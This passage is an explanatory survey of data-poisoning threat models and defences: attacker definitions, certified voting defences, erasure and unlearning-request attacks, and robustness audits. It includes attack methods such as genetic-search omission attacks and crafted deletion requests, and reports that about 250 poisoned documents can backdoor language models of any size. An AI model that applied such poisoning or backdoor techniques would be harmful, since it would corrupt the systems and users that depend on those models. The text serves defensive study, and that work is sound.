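| Strong contamination | Replacing | All of it | Attacker | Nasty noise; adaptive TV contamination |

### Names with more than one meaning

Authors use several of these names inconsistently, so a theorem's title or abstract may not show which attacker it covers.

"Strong contamination" can mean that the attacker can only add points, as in the 2017 paper on learning a Gaussian. In "strong malicious noise", the attacker can't choose which points to corrupt.

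Papers also use "weak" differently. Canonne and colleagues use "weak contamination" for an attacker who commits before the data is drawn. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022), on detecting when a data stream's behavior changes, calls its attacker "weakly adversarial". This attacker may alter at most a share η of any sufficiently long stretch of the stream, and may not use knowledge of the whole dataset to hide the changes in behavior. Canonne and colleagues' attacker has no such limit on each stretch.

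A "blind" attacker here knows the data distribution but not the sample. According to Deng and colleagues, Beatson, Wang and Liu called this attacker "informed" in 2016 and used "blind" for one that doesn't know the distribution either. The "oblivious" attacker of Mukhoty and colleagues has no access to the true model that generates the labels, while most authors let an oblivious attacker know the distribution. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019), for example, uses "oblivious" for corrupting the distribution and "adaptive" for corrupting the sample after inspecting it. In online learning, as Blanc, Lange and colleagues note, an "adaptive" attacker responds to the algorithm's earlier behavior.

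The name "Huber" causes the most confusion. In Huber's own model, the attacker is blind, meaning it can't see the clean points. Vallinayagam and colleagues use "adaptive-Hub" for an attacker that sees every clean point before adding its own, and Mukhoty and colleagues use "Huber" for one that changes labels blindly.

*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) uses the term "Huber contamination" for a regression problem, in which the learner predicts a number from a set of inputs. The examples open to attack are chosen at random, and the attacker may change the number to be predicted but not the inputs. The paper proves that if the attacker could also change the inputs, every algorithm's average squared error on the clean data would be at least a fixed multiple of η. Huber's original model lets the attacker choose the inputs, so the paper's guarantees don't automatically apply to it.

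## Transfers that follow from the definitions

A new algorithm rarely needs a separate proof for each of the eleven attackers in the table above. Often one attacker can do everything that another can, and then results carry over with no extra work.

Attacker A can imitate attacker B if, whatever B does, A has a way to give the learner data with the same distribution. Two things follow:

- Any guarantee against A also holds against B. If B had a strategy that defeated the learner, A could copy it.
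- Any attack that works for B also works for A, so a proof that no learner can withstand B applies to A as well.

A relabelling attacker is a replacement attacker who changes only the labels. A learner that withstands replacement at a given poisoning rate therefore also withstands relabelling at that rate.

A guarantee against a weaker attacker does not by itself imply one against a stronger attacker. The die tester in the last section withstood the blind attacker but not the full-view one. Extending a guarantee to a stronger attacker takes a theorem, such as Blanc and Valiant's result about running a learner on a random part of a larger dataset. Some attackers can't imitate each other. For example, an attacker who can only add data can't remove a thick coin's edge landings, and one who can only erase data can't create edge landings for a thin coin.

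### How a full-view attacker imitates a blind one

Suppose a blind replacement attacker has chosen a distribution D′ within total variation distance η of the clean distribution D. Some coupling then pairs a draw x from D with a draw x′ from D′ so that the two differ with probability at most η. A full-view attacker can use this coupling as a recipe:

1. Read the clean sample x₁, …, xₙ.
2. For each xᵢ, draw x′ᵢ from the coupling, given that its partner is xᵢ.
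3. Replace xᵢ with x′ᵢ wherever the two differ.

The learner receives n independent draws from D′, exactly as it would from the blind attacker. For example, if D is a fair coin and D′ lands heads 55% of the time, the attacker leaves every head alone and turns each tail into a head with probability 0.1, independently of the other tosses, even though it sees the whole sample.

The difficulty is that the number of changes can exceed the full-view attacker's budget. Each point changes with probability up to η, independently of the others, so the number of changes follows a binomial distribution. With n = 1,000 and η = 0.05, its mean is 50 and its standard deviation is about 6.9. A full-view attacker at the same rate may change at most 50 points, and the number of changes exceeds that limit about 46% of the time.

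A guarantee against a fixed number of replacements can fail when the number is random, as a contrived example shows. Suppose every clean point is 0, and the learner fails exactly when more than 50 of its 1,000 training points are ones. A full-view attacker with 50 replacements can never make it fail. A blind attacker who independently changes each point to a 1 with probability 0.05 makes 50 changes on average, but makes more than 50, and so succeeds, 46% of the time.

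A little slack in the budget solves the problem. With 1,000 points, the recipe needs more than 70 changes only about 0.2% of the time. A guarantee against the full-view attacker at a rate of 7% therefore covers the blind attacker at 5%, with 0.002 added to the failure probability. Larger samples need less slack relative to their size. With 100,000 points, three standard deviations above the mean is about 5,207 changes, or 5.2%. Doubling the rate, as Hopkins and colleagues do, increases the error by only a constant factor, and for 1,000 points the chance of needing more than the resulting 100 changes is below one in a billion.

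Blanc and Valiant keep the budget fixed instead. When the recipe exceeds the budget, their full-view attacker undoes its highest-cost changes until the total fits. They prove that the attacker undoes at most 5√n changes on average, for any cost function. For plain replacement in the example, the average is under three. The undone changes matter only if the learner uses those points, and a learner that uses a random 10 of the 1,000 points will draw one of them less than 3% of the time. This argument also works when a few changes account for most of the cost, because the attacker undoes those first.

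Nasty noise needs no slack at all, because its quota already follows a binomial distribution.

### Converting one budget into another

A replacement attacker can also imitate an additive one at the same rate. Suppose the additive attacker plants 50 of the 1,000 points the learner receives. The replacement attacker starts with 1,000 clean points, picks 50 at random to overwrite, and treats the other 950 as the additive attacker's clean sample. It can then plant the same points the additive attacker would, whether or not that attacker looks at the data first.

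A replacement attacker needs a slightly higher rate to imitate full-view erasure. If an erasure attacker removes 50 of 1,000 points, the learner receives 950. A replacement attacker who starts with 950 clean points can draw 50 more from the clean distribution, which it knows, and work out which 50 of the 1,000 the erasure attacker would remove. It then overwrites any of its original points on that list with the extra draws that are not on it. This takes at most 50 replacements among 950 points, or 5.3%, compared with 5% for erasure.

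A replacement is one deletion plus one insertion, so an attacker allowed 20 insertions or deletions in total can imitate an attacker allowed 10 replacements. An attacker limited to replacements can't exactly imitate even one insertion, because it can't change the size of the dataset.

Papers count these changes differently. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure an attack by the number of examples that appear in only one of the two datasets, clean or poisoned, so a replacement counts as two. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, count a replacement as one. They list six attackers: one who inserts, one who deletes, one who modifies, and three who combine modifying with one or both of the others. They leave out the combination of inserting and deleting alone because, they argue,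 k deletions and k insertions have the same effect as k modifications.

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines five attackers. Four respectively replace, relabel, add or remove up to b examples, and the fifth can remove up to b and add up to b. A budget of ten therefore allows five replacements in Levine and Feizi's model, but ten in the broadest models of the other two papers.

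### Certificates from a vote

A certificate for a training set and a test input guarantees that the prediction on that input would be the same for every training set within a stated number of changes of the given one. Because it covers every such training set, it holds whatever the attacker knows and needs no assumption about the clean distribution. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

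Levine and Feizi's method splits the training set into parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function, which turns an example's content into a number, assigns each example to a part. This assignment must not depend on any other example. If the developer instead cut a list into consecutive blocks, inserting one example at the top could shift examples across every boundary and change all the models. Training must also be deterministic, so that a model changes only if its part does.

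Suppose there are 100 parts, and the models vote 70 to 30 for "spam" over "not spam". Inserting or deleting an email changes one part and, at worst, flips the vote of the model trained on it, which shrinks the gap by two. After 19 such changes the vote is at least 51 to 49, so the prediction is still "spam". After 20 it could be 50 to 50, and the result would depend on how the method breaks ties.

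Replacing one email can change two parts, since the old email may be in one part and the new email in another. Nine replacements can change 18 parts, which is safe, while ten can change 20.

| Kind of change | Parts it can alter | Changes the 70–30 vote surely survives |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting or deleting | 1 | 19 |
| Replacing | 2 | 9 |
| Relabelling, if the hash uses the label | 2 | 9 |
| Relabelling, if the hash ignores the label | 1 | 19 |

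The budget can also cover a mixture, such as five replacements and nine insertions. If the attacker can't insert, delete or reorder examples, the developer can assign examples to parts by position. Each replacement then alters only one part, so 19 replacements can't change the vote's outcome. Gao and colleagues use this simpler split in the first version of one of their proofs and switch to a hash for attackers who can reorder the data.

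Assuming a weaker attacker can make the guarantee much larger in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions, which covers only four replacements. For an attacker who can only change labels, they certified at least half against more than 300 changes. If only labels can be poisoned, every model in their ensemble can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be divided among the models.

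### Certificates from random selection

Chen and colleagues' models also vote, but each one trains on a random selection of the data, so the same example can reach several models. Suppose there are 50,000 examples, each model trains on 1,000 random draws with replacement, and 70% of all possible selections lead to one answer and 30% to another. If an attacker replaces ρ examples, the share of selections that avoid all of them is

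q = (1 − ρ/50,000)^1,000.

At worst, the attacker flips every vote in the remaining share, 1 − q. The leading answer then loses up to 1 − q and the other answer gains the same amount, which shrinks the gap between them by up to 2(1 − q). The prediction is safe while 2(1 − q) is at most 0.4, which allows up to 11 replacements.

The same formulas allow 16 insertions or 25 deletions. Deletions do the least harm because they put nothing new into any model. They leave only the original selections that avoid the deleted examples. A certificate for an attacker who can mix all three kinds of change allows 11 changes in total. In practice, the developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of trained models, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

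A developer usually computes a certificate from data that may already contain poison. The certificate then guarantees that the clean training set would have produced the same prediction, provided that set is within the certified number of changes of the one the developer received. If an attacker can only insert or only delete examples, the developer needs the certificate for the opposite change. Recovering the clean set from one with planted examples takes deletions, so the figure that protects against an insertion-only attacker in this example is 25, not 16.

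### When the attacker targets one test example

A certificate covers an attacker who targets a particular test input. Gao and colleagues ask when a learner can withstand such an attacker on most test inputs. They measure the attacker's success by finding the worst permitted poisoning for each test example separately and averaging the resulting errors. An attacker who wants to raise the overall error must instead choose one poisoned dataset for all the test examples.

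A guarantee against targeted poisoning also covers indiscriminate poisoning by definition, because the targeted error rate is never lower than the overall one. The targeted rate can be much higher. If an attacker can ruin any one of 1,000 test predictions but never two at once, it can raise the overall error by only 0.1 percentage points, but its targeted error rate is 100%.

Gao and colleagues consider classes of rules that a learner can learn from enough clean data, whatever the distribution, provided that some rule in the class labels everything correctly. They prove that whether such a class stays learnable under poisoning depends on how the attacker's budget b grows with the number of training examples m. If b/m tends to zero as m grows, the class stays learnable, and the learner can issue certificates.

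The proof uses a vote among about √(bm) models, each trained on about √(m/b) examples. With a million examples (m) and an attacker budget of 100 (b), there are 10,000 models with 100 examples each, up to constant factors, and the attacker can reach about 1% of them. If the data grows to a billion examples and the budget to 1,000, the attacker can reach about 0.1% of the models, and each model is more accurate because it trains on 1,000 examples.

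The final predictor is a vote, however, which may not be a rule from the original class. Gao and colleagues avoid this when the attacker can't predict the learner's random choices. The learner can then train a single model on 100 examples picked at random from the million. An attacker with a budget of 100 gets poison into that sample at most 1% of the time, but this method gives no certificates.

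If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small, the guarantee can fail completely. Gao and colleagues' counterexample has two parallel circles in three-dimensional space, one above the origin and one below. Points on the upper circle are labeled +1 and points on the lower circle −1, so a plane through the origin separates them. To attack a chosen point, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the mirror-image arc of the other circle. A different plane through the origin, tilted steeply enough to cut off both arcs, now separates the labels perfectly.

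The poisoned data looks exactly like clean data from a different rule. Any learner that can learn such rules from clean data will, with enough examples, learn that rule and get the target wrong. The attacker can do this for almost every target, so the targeted error rate approaches 100%. The attack only flips labels, so by the imitation rule a replacement attacker can carry it out with the same result.

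This is a worst case over distributions. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, an ordinary learner of such planes can succeed if the attacker's share of the data is small compared with 1/√d.

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a more precise limit. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a test input correctly, the conjecture implies that no defence with N training examples can withstand more than about N/n poisoned ones. A voting defence can split the data into parts of about n examples and train a model on each, so that an attacker has to change the votes of a fixed fraction of about N/n models. If the conjecture is true, voting is the best possible defence up to a constant factor.

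Gao and colleagues' positive result guarantees that some learner is safe, but that learner need not be ordinary training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents compromised models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A fixed number of documents becomes a vanishing share of a dataset as it grows, and protection is possible in that case under the theorem.

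### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Voting is still the most common basis for certificates. Its main drawback is that each model trains on little data. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much this can reduce accuracy on networks of linked items, where few items have labels. On one standard dataset with seven classes, splitting the labels into 281 parts leaves about four per part. With only 80 parts, accuracy falls from 79% to about 40%. To address this, they have each model fill in missing labels or links with its own predictions before the final training. These additions depend only on trusted data and the model's own part, so one poisoned label still affects only one vote.

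*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models. Changing one generated word affects all the later ones, so the method has the models vote on each word, or on a whole phrase, before continuing. In one test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small model on each. For the median test request, an attacker needed at least 249 insertions or deletions to make the system call a different valid tool. By the conversion above, the system withstands 124 replacements for that request.

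The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel removes the delay but takes far more hardware. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, so it assumes that nobody poisoned the original model.

The certificates may also understate how much poisoning an ensemble can withstand. The usual calculation assumes that one poisoned example can change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label changes each model can withstand, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the ensemble's vote. If changing each vote in the 70–30 example took five label changes, the attacker would need 100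 to force a tie, and the prediction would survive 99 instead of 19.

With this method, splitting the training data into fewer parts can give stronger certificates. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 label changes with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. A single model trained on all the data still had some certified predictions at 1,000 label changes, while a vote among 1,000 models under the usual assumption can't certify more than 500. For neural networks, the calculation is exact only in the limit of infinite width, and it covers only relabelling.

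*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes the attacker in more detail. It sets separate limits on the number of altered training examples, how far each input may move, how far each label may change, and how much the attacker may alter the test input. The last limit lets the certificate cover backdoor triggers. The method combines random selection with random noise, and a certificate can loosen one limit by tightening another. The attacker can't insert or delete examples, so a certificate for ten altered examples doesn't automatically cover ten inserted ones.

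Some methods certify a single model directly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) does this for standard training procedures without modifying them. It expresses the attack as an optimisation problem whose solution determines whether any permitted poisoning succeeds. Solving such problems can take a great deal of computation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier exact method of this kind, for relabelling attacks, is practical only for datasets of a few hundred training examples.

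## Erasure-only attacks: what deletion alone can do

An erasure-only attacker deletes points without adding or altering any, so every point the learner receives is a real draw from the clean distribution. The learner can still go wrong because it treats the points it sees as typical of the whole. If a shop deletes its one-star reviews, for example, the remaining reviews are honest but the average rating is too high.

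### How far deletion can move a mean

Suppose the clean data is a large sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker may delete 5% of it. To lower the mean, the attacker deletes the largest 5%, which are the points above 1.645. These points average 2.063, so the mean of the rest is

−0.05 × 2.063 / 0.95 ≈ −0.109.

No other deletion of this size moves the mean further. If the attacker kept any point larger than one it deleted, it could lower the mean more by swapping the two. If it deleted less than 5%, it could still lower the mean by removing more points above it. The attacker hardly needs to see the sample, because a blind attacker can apply the rule "drop everything above 1.645".

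An attacker who inserts 5% of the data can move the plain mean as far as it likes, just like the attacker who replaced five of the hundred measurements.

Deletion can do more damage when the data isn't normal, but a known standard deviation still limits how far it can move the mean. Suppose the overall mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let the deleted share η have average a, and let the rest have average b. Then ηa + (1 − η)b = 0. The variance, which is 1, is at least ηa² + (1 − η)b², and substituting for a turns this lower bound into b²(1 − η)/η. So b, the mean after deletion, can't be further from zero than √(η/(1 − η)).

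| Share deleted | Largest shift, normal data | Largest shift, any data with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.027 | 0.101 |
| 5% | 0.109 | 0.229 |
| 10% | 0.195 | 0.333 |
| 20% | 0.350 | 0.500 |

When the attacker can delete 5% of the points, the worst case is a distribution with 95% of its points at −0.23 and the other 5% at 4.36. The high points bring the mean to 0, and deleting them all moves it to −0.23. Statisticians call a dataset resilient if deleting any small fraction of it barely moves its mean. Resilience also helps against inserted points.

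### When the answer depends on a rare point

A learner can often limit the effect of planted points, for example by using the median, but it can't recover a point that the attacker has deleted. Deletion is therefore a worse threat than planting when the answer depends on evidence that is rare in the clean data. Ben-David and colleagues constructed a class of distributions that shows how much harm deletion can do.

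The learner estimates a distribution from samples, knowing only that it belongs to a certain class. The class is learnable if, for any target error ε in total variation distance and any failure probability δ, some sample size is enough for every distribution in the class. When an attacker corrupts a share η of the data, some extra error is unavoidable, so the class still counts as learnable if, for some constant α, the learner can always get its error down to αη + ε.

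To construct the class, list all finite sets of whole numbers and call the i-th set Aᵢ. For each set and each whole number j, the class contains one distribution with three parts:

| Part | Probability |
|---|---|
| A common point, the same in every distribution | 1 − 1/j |
| The members of Aᵢ, all equally likely | 1/j − 1/j² |
| An identifying point, which encodes i and j | 1/j² |

The members of Aᵢ carry a tag that gives j but not i. The construction also works with any other function that grows faster than j in place of j².

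With clean data, the learner looks for an identifying point. If it finds one, it reads off i and j, which determine the distribution exactly. Otherwise it outputs the distribution that puts all the probability on the common point. Suppose the target error is 0.01. If j is 100 or more, the common point has at least 99% of the probability, so this output is within the target error. If j is below 100, the identifying point has a probability of more than one in 10,000, and 30,000 draws contain it at least 95% of the time.

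Let j be 100 and let a blind attacker erase one point in 10,000, which is just enough to remove the identifying point completely. About 300 of the learner's 30,000 draws come from Aᵢ. If Aᵢ has a trillion members, those draws are almost certainly all different.

The class also contains distributions that use only half of those trillion numbers. If the true distribution uses a randomly chosen half, the learner again sees about 300 different numbers scattered over the trillion, so it can't tell the two cases apart. The two distributions are about 0.005 apart, so no learner can reliably get within 0.0025 of the truth in both cases. That error is 25 times the corruption rate. Collecting more data doesn't help, because for any sample size the class contains sets large enough to cause the same problem.

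If j is 1,000, the attacker needs to erase only one point in a million, and the unavoidable error is about 0.00025, or 250 times the corruption rate. The ratio keeps growing with j, so no constant α works, and the class is not learnable under erasure.

### Why blind additions can't do the same

To prove that every learnable class survives blind additions, Ben-David and colleagues built a learner that works in four steps:

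1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Run the clean-data learner on every subset of the first part, and list the answers.
3. For each pair of answers, find the event whose probability differs most between them.
4. Choose the answer whose probabilities for these events best match their frequencies in the second part.

One of the subsets in step 2 consists of exactly the clean points, so at least one answer on the list is accurate. An attacker who plants fake identifying points only adds wrong answers to the list. In step 4, planted points change the frequency of any event by at most about η, so the accurate answer matches the frequencies to within about η. The chosen answer must match at least as well, so its error is at most 2η + ε.

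Step 2 fails against erasure because no subset of the sample contains the missing point. But if a class has a learner that withstands erasure, the same search over subsets produces a learner that withstands replacement, with a larger constant.

The proof shows what is possible, but the method isn't practical. If the first part has 100 points, it has about 10³⁰ subsets.

Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record on the output, so it might seem to rule out learners that depend on a rare point. Under pure differential privacy, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every class learnable under this condition stays learnable when an attacker can add, erase and replace records. For such a class, some finite list of distributions includes a close match for every member, so the learner only has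 to pick the best match from the list.

Approximate differential privacy, which allows a small probability of breaking that limit, gives no such protection. A learner can satisfy it on the class above by counting how often each identifying point appears and ignoring low counts, but an attacker can still erase the point.

In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) describe a full-view attacker that defeats every learner for this class without knowing the true distribution. It deletes identifying points until none remain or it reaches its budget, then uses any remaining budget on random deletions. They also prove that a full-view attacker can defeat the class by adding points, so the class is protected against additions only when the attacker is blind. They call the learning problem "somewhat contrived", but as a counterexample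 it rules out any general theorem that learnable classes survive erasure.

### Omission attacks on trained classifiers

Practical attacks usually combine deletion with other changes. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) tests deletion alone. The attacker picks one test example and deletes training examples so that the retrained model gives that example a chosen wrong label. The attacker can delete at most the square root of the number of training examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, most trials used 200 images of each of two digits, and the attacker deleted 20 of the 400.

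An attacker that knows the model can test deletions by retraining. The most successful method was a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of examples to delete, keeps the two most damaging sets, and combines them, with random changes, to produce new ones. An attacker that doesn't know the model can delete the examples most similar to the target, except those that already have the wrong label the attacker wants the target to receive.

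These are the main success rates for the two methods:

| Data | Model under attack | Genetic search, model known | Deleting similar examples, model unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two digits | Small neural network | 100% | 45% |
| Artificial points in a plane | Small neural network | 88% | 65% |
| Artificial points in a plane | Decision tree | 85% | 90% |
| Artificial points in a plane | Naive Bayes | 58% | 17% |
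| IMDB film reviews | Convolutional network | 80% | – |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-18 | – | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG11 | – | 14% |

The models' overall accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 14.5% of the time on average against VGG11 and MobileNetV2. In an earlier benchmark, attacks that alter training images succeeded 8.5% of the time on average against the same two networks.

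The attack succeeds most often on very small training sets, where 20 examples are 5% of the data and may include most of the ones resembling the target. It usually failed against the CIFAR-10 models, which were trained on 2,500 photographs. A defender can't catch the attack by inspecting the remaining examples one by one, since they are all genuine. But Barash and colleagues point out that a defender who knows how many examples there should be may notice that some are missing.

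### How few observations can reverse a finding

Statisticians have studied the same problem without an attacker. Surveys fail to reach some people, and others refuse to answer. These people may differ from those who respond, so it is useful to know how few missing observations could change a study's conclusion.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, examined a trial in Mexico that expanded access to small loans for about 16,500 households. A regression estimated the effect on business profit, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power:

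| Households dropped | Estimated effect per two weeks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.55 | 5.88 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| 15 | 7.03 | 2.55 |

The original estimate was not statistically significant, so a change of sign alone would mean little. But dropping 15 households, or 0.09% of the sample, turns it into a significant gain.

Trying every possible deletion would take too long. A dataset of 400 observations has more than a billion subsets of four, and rerunning the regression without each one would take 33 years at one second per run. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate an influence score for each observation, which estimates how much the result would change without it. They add up the most extreme scores until the total is large enough to reverse the conclusion, then rerun the regression without those observations to check. In the Mexican trial, the scores predicted that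 dropping one household would raise the estimate from −4.55 to 0.40, and the rerun confirmed it.

They also consider a conclusion fragile when the signal is small relative to the noise. The signal is the change needed to reverse the conclusion, and the noise is roughly the standard error times the square root of the sample size. If the influence scores are normally distributed, dropping 1% of the observations can move the estimate by about 0.0266 times the noise. This is the same calculation as for the normal mean, apart from a small correction for the reduced sample size. For the original estimate in Mexico, the signal is only 0.006 times the noise.

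Collecting more data doesn't remove this sensitivity. The usual 95% margin of error, 1.96/√n times the noise, shrinks as the sample grows, while the effect of dropping 1% of the data stays about the same. With normally distributed scores, that effect exceeds the margin of error once there are more than about 5,400 observations. This can happen even if the regression model is exactly right and the data has no outliers. However, some of the findings that Broderick and colleagues examined survive the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

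If the method finds a small set whose removal reverses a conclusion, rerunning the analysis without that set proves that the conclusion is fragile. The conclusion may still be fragile if the method finds no such set, because the scores are approximate. For example, two extreme points close together can each have a low score because the other still holds the regression line in place when one is removed. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) tests whether fast approximations can detect sets of less than 1% of the data whose removal changes a conclusion.

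To prove that a conclusion is stable, an auditor needs a lower bound on the number of observations someone would have to drop to overturn it. Such a bound is a certificate against an erasure-only attacker. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) introduced an early auditing algorithm for regressions with few variables. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) added several more, including a fast one for regressions with a single yes-or-no treatment, like the one in Mexico.

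That case is easier because the estimate is the difference between two group averages. To raise it as much as possible with 15 deletions, an auditor needs to consider deleting only the lowest profits in the treated group and the highest in the other, and there are 16 ways to divide the deletions between them. For regressions in general, finding the most damaging deletions is computationally hard in the worst case. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) notes that passing such an audit also shows that the result would hold in any population that differs only by lacking a small fraction of its members.

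Rankings of AI models can be just as sensitive. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that moved into first place had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets are rare and weigh heavily in the ranking.

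### Attacks through deletion requests

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted, which gives an attacker a legal way to remove training examples. A trained model retains information from records after they are deleted from storage, and removing their influence from the model is called machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exact methods, which retrain on the remaining data with less computation than retraining from scratch, from approximate methods, which adjust the finished model directly.

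If a company handles deletion requests by retraining exactly on the remaining data, a malicious requester is an erasure-only attacker who can delete only the records it controls. In Blanc and Valiant's framework, deleting anyone else's record has infinite cost. An attacker with many accounts can choose from more records to delete.

*Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining* (2024) studies an attacker who can only request deletions. The attacker chooses requests to make the model's predictions less fair while keeping the model accurate, so that nobody notices. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) describes two forms of attack developed by Zhao and colleagues. The attacker either submits all the requests at once or spreads them over time, planning their order and timing to do the most damage with the least risk of detection. Both forms had high success rates across several datasets and unlearning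 methods.

Honest deletion requests aren't random either. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that researchers often test unlearning methods by deleting randomly chosen examples. It models people who decide whether to request deletion based on how well the trained model predicts their record, or on how easily an outsider could tell that the record was in the training data. They can check either without seeing the rest of the training set. A method that passes a test on random deletions may still fail when requests follow such a pattern.

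Deletions can also expose people whose data remains. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can use deletions to reconstruct nearly all the training data, even if the company retrains perfectly after each deletion request.

Some attacks require inserting data as well as deleting it. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes attackers who plant poisoned examples together with other examples that cancel their effect, then ask the company to delete the second group. After exact retraining, only the clean data and the poison remain, so a guarantee against an additive attacker covers the final model if the guarantee allows for that much poison. The attacker's advantage is that the model behaves normally when tested before the deletion.

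Other attackers ask the company to delete data it never had. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023), a user submits altered versions of their own records, and unlearning them damages the model. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of attack on unlearning methods that train the model to do badly on the examples it should forget. Requests to forget 10 to 100 crafted images cut accuracy to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10%, and 0.4% on the larger ImageNet dataset. When the attacker could only query the model, the figures were 8.5% and 1.3%.

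Under approximate unlearning, a request to delete an example that was never in the training data puts new information into the model, so a guarantee against erasure doesn't cover it. Exact retraining would be unaffected, since there would be nothing to remove. A company that uses approximate unlearning has to check whether each requested example was in its training data. Huang and colleagues tested six ways of checking on images that differed only slightly from real training examples. None could filter out the malicious requests without also blocking many legitimate ones.

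## From surviving deletions to surviving inserted points

Deleting points from a normal sample moves its mean only a little, while inserting points can move it any distance. But if deletions have little effect on an estimate from clean data, a learner can use that stability to protect the estimate from inserted points. If deletions change the estimate a lot, a full-view attacker can often turn a deletion attack into one that only adds points.

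### Resilience

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) describes insertion as a game. Alice, the attacker, receives (1 − η)n clean points, adds ηn of her own, and passes all n to Bob, who must estimate the mean of the clean ones. Alice sees every clean point and knows Bob's method, so she is a full-view additive attacker.

Bob could discard points that lie far from most of the others, but in high dimensions Alice can still move the average a long way. If each point has 10,000 independent normal coordinates with standard deviation 1, a typical clean point is about 100 away from the mean. Alice can put all her points at one spot at that distance, where none of them looks unusually far away. If they make up 10% of the data, they move the average by 10.

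Bob needs a property that points bunched together like this would violate. Steinhardt and colleagues use the following one:

A set of points is (σ, ε)-resilient around a centre μ if every subset containing at least a 1 − ε fraction of the points has a mean within σ of μ.

In other words, deleting up to a share ε of the points always leaves a mean within σ of μ. (Here σ is a distance, not a standard deviation.)

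### Recovering the mean after insertions

If η is below one half and the clean points are resilient to losing a fraction η/(1 − η) of them, then Bob can estimate μ to within 2σ, whatever points Alice inserts.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 points are clean and 100 are Alice's, so η = 0.1 and η/(1 − η) = 1/9. Bob searches for any group of 900 points that is resilient to losing 100 of them, and outputs its centre μ′.

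1. The search always succeeds, because the 900 clean points are such a group. Bob may find a different one.
2. Bob's group leaves out only 100 of the 1,000 points, so it contains at least 800 of the clean ones.
3. These shared points are what remains of the clean set after deleting at most 100 of its 900 points. Their mean is therefore within σ of μ.
4. They are also what remains of Bob's group after deleting at most 100 of its 900 points, so their mean is within σ of μ′.
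5. The distance between μ and μ′ is therefore at most 2σ.

For general η, the two groups share at least (1 − 2η)n points out of (1 − η)n. The share missing from each is at most

1 − (1 − 2η)/(1 − η) = η/(1 − η).

Bob never learns which points are Alice's, and his group may contain all 100 of them. The group can pass the test only if deleting them would hardly move its mean, which means they do little harm. Suppose Alice puts her points at 1,000 and the clean points average about 0. A group with 800 clean points and her 100 has a mean of about 111, which falls to about 0 when her points are deleted. No centre is close to both values, so the group fails.

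The proof is deterministic, so if the clean points are resilient, the bound holds for every choice Alice could make after seeing them. Bob needs an upper limit on η but doesn't need to know σ, because he can choose the group with the smallest σ.

### How large the error is

For a large standard normal sample and η = 0.1, the most damaging deletion removes the largest ninth of the points, which lie above 1.22 and average 1.70. The other eight ninths average −1.70/8, or about −0.213, so σ is 0.213 and Bob's error is at most 0.43.

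The last column of the table applies the earlier limit for any data with standard deviation 1:

| Share inserted | Share the clean data must be able to lose | Largest shift from that loss, normal data | Error bound, normal data | Error bound, any data with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.027 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.113 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 0.213 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
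| 20% | 25.0% | 0.424 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

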